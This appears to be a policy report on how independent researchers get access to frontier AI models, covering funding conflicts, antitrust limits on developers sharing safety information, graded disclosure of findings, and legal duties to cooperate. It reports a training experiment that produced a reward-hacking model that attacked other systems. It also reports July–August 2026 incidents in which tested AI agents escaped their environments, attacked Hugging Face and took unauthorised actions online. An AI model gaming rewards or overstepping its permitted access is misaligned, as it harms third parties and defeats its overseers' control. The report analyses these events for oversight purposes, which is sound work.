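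The model was also small enough to run on a single GPU. The largest models need many, and the timing of traffic between those GPUs could reveal something about the model's design, according to the 2024 pilot. The technical report gives no scores for Gemini, so it provides evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

The 2026 pilot kept the evaluators' questions secret but gave them only black-box access, so they could see no more of the model than an ordinary customer. Academics would gain more if the same method let them run a program that reads the model's activations. The main obstacle may be paperwork. Trask and colleagues report that encryption slows computing by less than 5%, and that legal agreements and code review are now the bottleneck. Unlike Google, a doctoral student cannot assign lawyers to a pilot for months, and so needs a standard agreement that someone else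 has already negotiated.

### Who gets in, and what open models can replace

Developers' existing programmes mostly let the company choose the researchers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects outside testers through an application process and commissions work from them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, none of which is a university, among the outside experts it works with to test its models, including Gemini 3.

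Selection can favour people with the right contacts. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers in 2024 had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and that some applicants never got a reply. A company is entitled to choose its consultants, but the researchers it turns down may include those most likely to find something it missed.

The information that comes with access also varies. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed to METR, a non-profit, that its findings did not contradict the company's own results. This gave METR some assurance, but it had to take OpenAI's word for it. Safety institutes often get more under their own agreements than such programmes offer.

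Researchers do much of the remaining work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can fine-tune these models, read the activations and remove the safeguards without asking permission or risking an account ban. Institutes also use open-weight models. NIST reported that CAISI evaluated one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

Researchers can use open models to develop methods, such as a deception detector, and publish them for developers to try on their own models. Some findings also carry over to closed models, as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 did. But researchers can't assume that a finding will, because developers train their models on different data and with different methods. Researchers also can't use an open model to test whether OpenAI's filters work or to find out what an agent did inside Anthropic last month.

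Outsiders may also fall behind in their research tools. *Model access for third-parties*, an online forum post, warns of a growing gap between the models available to developers' employees and those available to everyone else. Safety researchers increasingly want AI systems to do part of their work. A team inside a company could have an unreleased model write and run its experiments while a university group waits for the public version, which may refuse to help with research on dangerous behaviour.

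## Can researchers stay independent of the companies that supply them?

A university group that gets access to the internals of a frontier model still depends on the developer for its next paper. This gives the group a conflict of interest, an interest that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable than normal. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) use a similar definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* and add that people with a conflict don't necessarily act on it.

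A company can influence outside researchers by choosing what to fund, granting or withdrawing access, reviewing papers before publication, and hiring the researchers. There is far more evidence on funding than on the other three.

### Choosing what to fund

A company can change what a field finds by supporting researchers whose topics and methods already suit it, without asking anyone to alter a result. Suppose ten honest groups each run ten tests of safeguards. Five groups use a method that finds a fault in 20% of tests, and five use one that finds a fault in 60%. Together they report 40 faults in 100 tests. If a company then pays the first five groups to run three times as many tests, the combined rate falls from 40% to 30% (60 faults in 200 tests), although the safeguards are no better.

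*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, joint work or employment. These ties were especially common in research on why people share false news, which directs attention to users, and rare in research on how the platforms work, which directs attention to the product. But the data can't show whether companies changed researchers' interests or picked researchers who already had those interests.

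The pattern in AI research is weaker. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects. The ten fields they cited most received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none. These figures probably understate companies' role, because authors may forget to acknowledge a grant or not think of free computing as funding.

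*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the share was only 6% at the universities. A lack of data may explain much of the shortage in both groups, since academics can't study how people use a chatbot without the company's logs.

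### Granting and withdrawing access

A developer can close a researcher's account in minutes, whereas a grant usually lasts a year or more. Researchers who will need access to a developer's next model therefore have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one, even if nobody has threatened them. No one has measured how often they do so, and it would be hard to, because criticism left out of a paper isn't visible to readers.

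Social media research shows that a small group of researchers can have most of the contact with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted the years in which each author had funding from a company or worked with one. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Almost all authors with six or more papers in the leading journals had a company tie, as did about a third of the academic editors who handled the papers. After allowing for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no company ties among its authors, editors and reviewers.

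That last estimate is less alarming than it sounds. It relies on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, and it counts any recent tie to any of the four companies, including a single joint paper. Such ties may not have affected a reviewer's opinion. Companies may also seek out researchers who are already successful, in which case the ties would result from a good career rather than cause it.

### Reviewing papers before publication

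A developer can use a fixed delay before publication to repair a fault, but if it has a right of approval, it can block the paper. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval to publish, but they don't measure how many partnerships require it. Papers that companies block rarely become public, so readers can't tell from the published literature how often this happens.

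If a company has to approve what its employees publish, joint authorship also gives it control over the work of their university co-authors. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers published since 2000 on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced today's chatbots. About a quarter had authors from both companies and other institutions. Among the papers from 2024, more than one in three had an author from a company. They cite the case of Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who said in 2020 that the company had fired her over a paper on bias in AI.

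The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that any restrictions on what Alignment Project grantees publish depend on the funding source and the type of project. Grantees own the intellectual property they produce, but the Alignment Project receives a free licence to it that it can pass on to others. A mathematician with a government grant may face no publication restrictions, but would need to check the grant agreement to be sure.

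### Hiring the researchers

Researchers who hope to work for a developer may avoid annoying it, and a critic who joins one usually stops criticising it in public. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. That figure indicates how common such moves are, but not whether the researchers wrote differently before they moved.

High salaries at AI companies also unintentionally weaken independent groups. Elizabeth Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, writes that recruitment is the main limit on METR's work and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes hiring harder. Former company employees can be valuable because they know where to look for problems. But they may still own shares in the company they are testing, so a group should ask about this before assigning the work.

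### How much company money changes drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsorship affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. It is a Cochrane review, which follows strict rules for finding and combining existing research. It covers 75 papers, as Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes.

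The Cochrane review found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 40 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 51 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had data on this. The review could not combine the findings on the size of reported benefits, so it does not estimate how much sponsors exaggerated them.

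Standard checks for faulty methods could not explain the difference. A company can run a careful trial and still compare its new drug with too low a dose of the old one. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists question framing and study design among the ways sponsors may influence an outcome. An AI developer could similarly pay for an honest test that uses only the attacks its safeguard handles well. Some of the difference in medicine may be harmless, though, because companies may choose to fund trials of the drugs most likely to work.

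The figure of 1.27 may not carry over to AI safety. Drug companies sponsor trials of their own products, while much alignment funding pays for theory or for work on openly available models. A drug company also clearly wants a favourable result, whereas a developer may have mixed feelings about a report that its model is very good at hacking, because the report could alarm regulators but impress customers. Outsiders can also repeat many tests of a released model within days, so they are more likely to catch an exaggerated claim.

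Other differences could make the bias worse. Drug trials have regulators and public registers, which make it harder to hide an unwelcome result, and most AI tests have neither. The studies of AI research count ties, topics and citations, but they don't compare the verdicts of company-paid and independent testers on the same models. Until someone makes that comparison, the drug trials give us good reason to suspect a similar bias in AI testing, but we can't use them to estimate its size reliably.

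### Who chose the Alignment Project's grantees?

OpenAI says its money did not influence which projects the fund chose. Formally, a Selection Board made the final decision after receiving recommendations from the assessment panel. The UK AI Security Institute also said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. In February 2026 it described the last stage slightly differently, as a review by experts and a "moderation board".

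Outsiders can check the published criteria, the list of grantees and the dates. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before the announcement that OpenAI had joined. But the rules and the announcement don't include the names of the panel or board members, the scores, any declared conflicts or a record of which backer paid for which project. These omissions matter because backers could score applications, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that backers other than the government may set different grant terms.

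At the average of £450,000 a project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the later money for the other 27. If the board ranked the proposals before OpenAI joined and then used the later money to fund the next ones on its list, OpenAI's claim is correct. AISI could settle this by publishing the date of the ranking and the backer of each project, which wouldn't embarrass any unsuccessful applicant.

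Companies can also influence a fund without scoring proposals. *How to apply* asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says its list of topics largely reflects what AISI's teams and collaborators had worked on, and refers applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for more ideas. These lists help newcomers, and AISI welcomed proposals on other subjects, but a cautious applicant will probably choose a topic already on a list.

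### Four protections compared

| Protection | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | One donor's power to pick projects and people | Donors may still score applications, or leave |
| Fixed publication rights | Vetoes and endless delays | Researchers may soften a paper to keep their access |
| Disclosure of access terms | Hidden dependence on a company | The dependence itself |
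| Public money | Reliance on company grants | Reliance on company models, and the government's own aims |

A pooled fund protects researchers best if it could survive the loss of any one donor. The Alignment Project could probably replace OpenAI's share. METR is funded by donations, and Barnes says it accepts them from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only until they make up half of its funding. That limit is generous, since an organisation that lost almost half its income would have to lay off staff. A forum post, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, raises the wider worry that gifts from a company's employees could become the main income of the groups meant to oversee it. Employees who own shares in their company lose money if it does badly, even though they may disagree with it.

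Researchers often leave out company ties when they decide for themselves what to disclose. In the social media study, 49% of articles had a company tie but only 20% revealed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules covered. Bosten and Kleinberg report that the main conferences on language processing did not require a disclosure statement, and suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

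Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people trust a biased expert more, according to research cited in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020). Researchers could make a disclosure more useful by stating which version of the model the company supplied, what they paid for it, and whether the company read the draft or could delay it. METR receives free access and model usage from companies, and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it could not remove.

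Public money now funds a smaller share of American research. Federal research spending fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, according to Elephant in the Lab's *Corporate influence as the modern thought police of AI research*, while the private share of all research spending rose above 70%. Public and non-profit funders still supported five times as many of the AI conference papers as companies did. More public grants would let researchers choose unpopular questions, but they would still have to ask developers for access to their models.

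Fixed publication rights are probably the most valuable of the four protections for a group that already has access. Researchers funded by a company can still publish awkward results, but a company with a veto can block them no matter who funds the work. A university can also insist on these rights in its next contract without waiting for a new fund or a change in the law.

### The case for working closely with developers

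Researchers who have little contact with AI companies may spend a year studying a weakness that the developer has already fixed, or misread a result that one of its engineers could have quickly explained. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed faults that institute testers had reported to them directly, and an independent paper might have taken months to prompt the same fixes.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Some of these papers introduced tools that many other researchers use, so the citations partly reflect real usefulness. They may also reflect famous authors and company publicity. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, which explains less than 2% of the variation. (Gnewuch and Ruas give 13.3%, but the correlation has to be squared.)

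*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on philosophers with ties to the AI industry, accepts that they have a conflict of interest but denies that it is significant. It argues that most work on AI ethics is critical of AI, partly because academic careers reward criticism. Researchers without company money also have interests. But a critical field can neglect the questions that would hurt a particular company most, and the philosophers the essay describes don't need a developer's permission to write.

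The benefits of working closely with companies may also be limited. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an Italian study in which research output rose with company funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. The best arrangement probably depends on the task. Researchers who help repair a safeguard need to work closely with the people who built it, while those who tell the public whether it works should not need the builders' approval. One person can do both jobs at different times, but a developer should not rely only on its repair partners to judge its safeguards.

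### Institutes depend on developers too

Government testers have public salaries, so no company can cut off their pay. They still need companies to send them models, and Anthropic showed in September 2026 that it could leave the British institute out. An institute that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether it will receive the next model. But companies also want the government's expertise and approval, which gives an institute more bargaining power than a university has.

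The British institute also runs a grant fund with money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft while it tests or works with all three. The money goes to outside researchers rather than the institute's own staff, which makes the conflict milder. But if the institute hopes for another contribution, it has one more reason to stay on good terms with the donor. It could avoid the problem by letting a separate body raise the money.

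Hiring creates ties in both directions. AISI says its technical staff of more than 100 includes senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They could hardly do the job without that experience, but some may want to return. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found former policymakers working for or advising major AI companies, and public officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. The researchers call for binding rules on dealings between government and industry. An institute could start by banning its staff from owning shares in the companies it tests and requiring them to wait before joining one.

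An institute could also publish each year how many models it requested from each developer and how many it received. A company that withheld a model after a critical report would then have to explain itself in public, without the institute having to accuse anyone.

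## How do competition, secrecy and speed get in the way?

A developer that builds a test for a new danger bears the whole cost, while its competitors get much of the benefit if it shares the test. Suppose four developers could each avoid losses worth 3 by using a common test that costs 8 to build. Together they would avoid losses of 12, so the test is worth building, but a developer that built it alone would lose 5. If all four split the cost, each pays 2 and gains 1. A developer that doesn't contribute while the other three pay does better, because it gains the full 3. But if two don't contribute, the other two would each have to pay 4 for something worth 3 to them, so nobody builds the test.

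Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same problem in preparations for accidents. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone would benefit from better preparation, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, restrict a product or keep staff on standby. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger for withdrawing a model limits what their managers can do later.

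Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players can avoid a disaster only if their joint contributions reach a threshold. When players don't know the threshold, cooperation collapses, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Developers face at least as much uncertainty about how capable a model must be before a serious accident becomes likely, and they risk losing customers if they wait. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

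Mengesha proposes a register of response plans. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Good plans could help a company win government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own plan required it could forfeit a bond. The register would expose gaps before an emergency. But a developer's plan to withhold a model is valuable information for its competitors, and exchanging such plans could create a legal problem.

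### What competitors may lawfully share

The main American law here is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these standards to cooperation between developers:

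| What competitors do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or build test tools together | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Report faults and incidents to each other | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Exchange release dates, price plans or customer data | Doubtful, because it helps them coordinate commercially |
| Hire the same auditor and all pause if one model fails | Doubtful, with some argument for the rule of reason |
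| Sign a contract to pause development | Considerable risk that a court condemns it outright |
| Divide up markets or agree a minimum price for safer models | Unlawful, even if the aim is to pay for safety work |
| Pause individually, without any agreement | Little risk |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could stop competing on its own without much legal risk. But the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance, and the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

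Companies can also break competition law by agreeing to do too little. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* describes a European case in which car makers worked together on reducing emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed on a common safety standard and promised each other not to exceed it.

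Antitrust law is a weak excuse for avoiding most research cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one either. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

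Companies may still hold back from sharing information if they aren't sure what is legal. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect competitors who copy their models by collecting the models' answers. The three companies were uncertain what the law allowed, even though this sharing is in all their interests.

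Competition law matters most for a joint slowdown. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) over an alleged agreement to slow development. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders at the other three had publicly agreed. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, which they say would make their subscriptions less valuable, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

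The plaintiffs may lose, since public support for an essay is not a contract. But the lawsuit shows what a cautious company lawyer worries about. According to Lawfare, one leading developer has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That condition makes commercial sense, but if the others accept it in writing, the companies will have made the kind of agreement that Felstead considers riskiest.

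### Four ways to reduce the legal risk

Felstead's first remedy is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under it, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that. The law probably covers joint safety tests already, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. The law also requires a contract, and Just Security argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research.

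Congress could instead exempt the exchange of safety information. It did so for cyber threats in 2015, and Felstead thinks a similar exemption for AI has considerable merit. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one that would cover threats such as loss of control over AI systems and cyber or biological attacks. Asianet Newsable relays a report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but in early November the Senate had not yet begun debating its version. By then the 2015 law was on a short extension to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Companies would hesitate to build a permanent exchange if Congress renewed the legal protection for only a few months at a time.

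The competition authorities could also publish guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began considering new ones in February 2026 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). The old guidelines offered some protection to small partnerships and to research that at least three independent groups could replace. Neither protection would help the few frontier companies much, so reviving the old guidelines would not be enough. Guidance also doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

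Finally, companies can describe a proposed project to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. This needs no new law, but the department may decline to answer, and Just Security says the process often takes months. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said in September that any developer with a concern could have a meeting.

Anthropic's Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time, though *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express,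 reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver.

Their suspicion of a slowdown is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers. It is much less convincing when companies are sharing a description of a fault. An exemption limited to technical safety information would meet most of Gomez's objection if it also required companies to share the same material with smaller companies and academics where possible.

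A university doesn't compete with a developer, so the two can usually share findings without antitrust risk. The risk returns if the university passes commercial information between developers. In July 2026 an American appeals court revived a lawsuit against casino hotels that had allegedly given private price and occupancy data to the same software company. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that another appeals court had rejected a similar case, so the law is unsettled. An academic group or institute that works with several developers should share information about faults and test methods, but not release dates.

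### Findings that outsiders cannot check

A precise description of an attack helps both researchers who want to repeat it and criminals who want to use it. Suppose an institute reports that its attack got past a safeguard in 30 of 1,000 attempts, but withholds the prompts. A university team then writes its own prompts and fails in all 1,000 attempts. The developer may have repaired the safeguard, the university's prompts may be weaker, or the institute may have counted answers as dangerous that the university would call harmless. Without the original prompts and answers, the university can't tell which explanation is right or improve on the attack.

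Classified results are harder still to use. A professor with a security clearance may be allowed to read one, but can't put it in a paper or show it to a student who lacks one. Because the field is international, many researchers could never get clearance from the government that classified the result. If the testers made a mistake, only a few people could notice it, and the faulty result can mislead policy for years.

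Commercial secrets cause similar difficulties, even when they pose no danger to the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real but faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. The faults let a model earn rewards by cheating, and the resulting model would attack other systems in simulations to get a high score. The finding is important, but outsiders would need the same environments to repeat the experiment, and releasing them would show competitors how Anthropic trains its models.

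Cooperation between companies can also lead to secrecy. Felstead found very few public details of how members of the Frontier Model Forum share information. Six large companies could therefore know about a weakness that no university researcher has heard of.

Graded disclosure tries to give each group as much as it can safely use:

| Who receives it | What they can see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
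| Everyone, at once | The kind of fault and how serious it is | Readers can't check it, and attackers learn where to look |
| Everyone, after a fixed delay | The method, without the most dangerous details | The model may be out of date by then |
| Approved researchers | Prompts, answers and scoring rules | Approval takes staff time and favours well-known groups |
| The developer and an institute | Everything needed to repair the fault | Nobody independent of both checks the result |
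| People with security clearance | Comparisons with government secrets | Most academics can't build on them |

Mengesha suggests a similar division for the register of response plans, in which the scenarios would be widely available and the responses restricted. The third row of the table offers academics the most, but each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. A sponsor could limit that risk by paying one independent team to repeat the full test in a secure setting and publish only whether it got the same result. Readers would still have to take the result on trust, but relying on two teams is better than relying on one.

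The original team can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file it withholds. If it releases the file years later, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the file hasn't changed. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help researchers who need the contents now.

### Grants that outlast several generations of models

Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the leading model on its capabilities index stays on top for a median of about seven weeks. The Alignment Project took 14 months from its call for applications to one of its first papers, long enough for eight or nine changes of leader at that pace. A two-year project under the same call would end after about 19 changes, and even a 90-day delay before publication would span almost two.

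These figures overstate the problem somewhat. People keep using a model after it is no longer top-ranked, so its faults still matter, and the next top-ranked model may be only a modest revision of it. But a researcher who proposes to measure how often one named model fails will probably produce results that are out of date.

Research lasts longer if it isn't tied to one model. A proof still holds after a new release if the new model meets its assumptions. Testing software, sound scoring methods and knowledge of general types of attack also carry over. An exact failure rate does not carry over, and a list of successful attack prompts may stop working within days if the developer blocks them.

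GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took to break into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, so the older figure soon became a poor guide to the leading model. The test worked for both models, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time, so the institute will need a harder network to learn much from the success rate of a still better model.

Training methods fall somewhere in between. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct several faults in a model's behaviour, but did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A method may have to be applied again after every round of further training, or may fail altogether. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment after more training.

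Developers also struggle to check their own work quickly enough. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. For about a month in April, it stopped all changes to the environments in use, and it found problems in over 10% of them. Since even a company with full access fell behind on its own checks, faster university research would solve only part of the problem.

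Sponsors could still help by paying researchers to run an existing test on each new model. A good test may take a year to write but a few days to rerun. Reruns rarely make an impressive paper, so grants should fund them explicitly.

### The testing accidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured test. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. That search began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office.

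A week later Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. An outside tester's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, so the models got online without breaking out of it, although they had been told that it was not connected. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

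In such tests, the developer supplies a model with reduced safeguards and the tester builds the environment and starts the runs, so each can easily assume that the other is watching. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the environment, and that its work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

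Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. By 31 August it had resumed both, with new rules for every outside organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

1. The test environment should normally have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation.
2. Before the real test, the model should try to escape under close human supervision.
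3. The tester should confirm that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task may look for a way around it elsewhere.
4. The instructions should tell the model what it may and may not touch.
5. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

These are sensible precautions, but they put most of the daily work on the tester. A safety institute can assign engineers to it, but a university group with one doctoral student would struggle and may decide to test only public models, which the rules don't cover. Anthropic's rules also leave open who pays if a tester follows them and the model still damages a third party's systems. Partners should settle that in the contract, along with who can stop a run and who must warn the victim.

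The accidents gave partners more reason to doubt each other's competence than their good faith. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all disclosed their own failures, and Anthropic resumed work with outside testers within weeks. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to find faults it had missed for months, and it later used the published details in simulations of its own models. This is good evidence for competitors sharing incident reports, which are among the least legally risky things they can exchange.

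Casar's office was less satisfied, complaining that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A developer that missed a problem both before release and for months afterwards needs people outside the company to check its systems.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which published reports on the Hugging Face breach alongside OpenAI's own. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was also planning an independent review with METR. Outside investigators can question a company's account, which its employees may find difficult to do. But they depend on the company for records, and two leading developers turned to METR, a small non-profit, within weeks of each other. METR already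 has trouble hiring, so a third accident that summer might have had to wait for an investigator.

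## Should developers be obliged to take part?

A law could oblige developers to disclose information such as the results of their safety tests, let outsiders test a model or audit the company, or do research jointly with academics and institutes. People who argue about "mandatory cooperation" often have only one of these in mind. A government can enforce disclosure much more easily than joint research.

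### What a law can enforce

A regulator can enforce a duty to disclose by setting a deadline and checking whether the documents arrive. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can demand information from online services under the Online Safety Act. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a court dismissed challenges to Ofcom's demands from Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok. The companies had complained about the cost of complying, but the court wanted proof of the extra cost that the demands caused, and it did not accept a company's size as proof. The case suggests that a large AI developer would struggle to defeat a well-drafted disclosure duty by calling it expensive, although it did not concern the testing of AI models.

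However, a company can disclose only what it knows. Anthropic took about three months to notice its model's April 2026 intrusion, so a duty to report incidents would not have produced a report of it in that time.

A duty to admit testers is harder to enforce fully. A regulator can check which version of a model the testers received, how long they had it and whether they could fine-tune it. But it can't easily make the company's engineers helpful. A reluctant company can take a week to answer each question and give answers that are correct but too brief to be useful.

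Joint research depends almost entirely on the participants' willingness. A law could make an engineer attend meetings with a university group, but the group would need the engineer's hunches about what to try next, and no inspector could tell whether the engineer was withholding them. The compulsory health-care collaborations described earlier had poor results even though all their members were public bodies.

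| Duty | What a regulator can check | What still depends on willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose information | Whether documents arrive on time and match other records | Looking for problems that nobody has noticed yet |
| Admit testers or auditors | The version, the kind of access and the number of days | Explanations, and quick help when something breaks |
| Do research jointly | Attendance and spending | Ideas, candour and the time of good engineers |

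### The rules in Europe, Illinois and California

The EU's AI Act obliges developers to disclose information and to give evaluators access to their models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access through an API or for the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. University researchers could be among the experts, but only if the Commission picks them, and they would investigate the Commission's question rather than their own.

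The EU's code of practice offers outsiders more. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they promise to give outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for testing within the rules. An academic group could apply for this access, but the developer sets the selection criteria and the code doesn't fix the number of evaluators.

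The code is on the third step of the scale of compulsion, because a sponsor sets the text and companies choose whether to sign it. Unlike most arrangements on that step, it is backed by a legal duty, since companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They also have to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they don't have to involve any. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this law and the European code. The document covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Academics can compare it with other developers' frameworks, but they can't tell from it whether OpenAI does what it describes.

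Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors can examine records that a company would never publish, so they may be able to tell whether the company follows its published framework. Academic researchers will benefit mainly if auditors hire them or if enough of the findings become public.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have given researchers a right to examine a model, though a register might still help a small university group show its credentials to a developer that had never heard of it.

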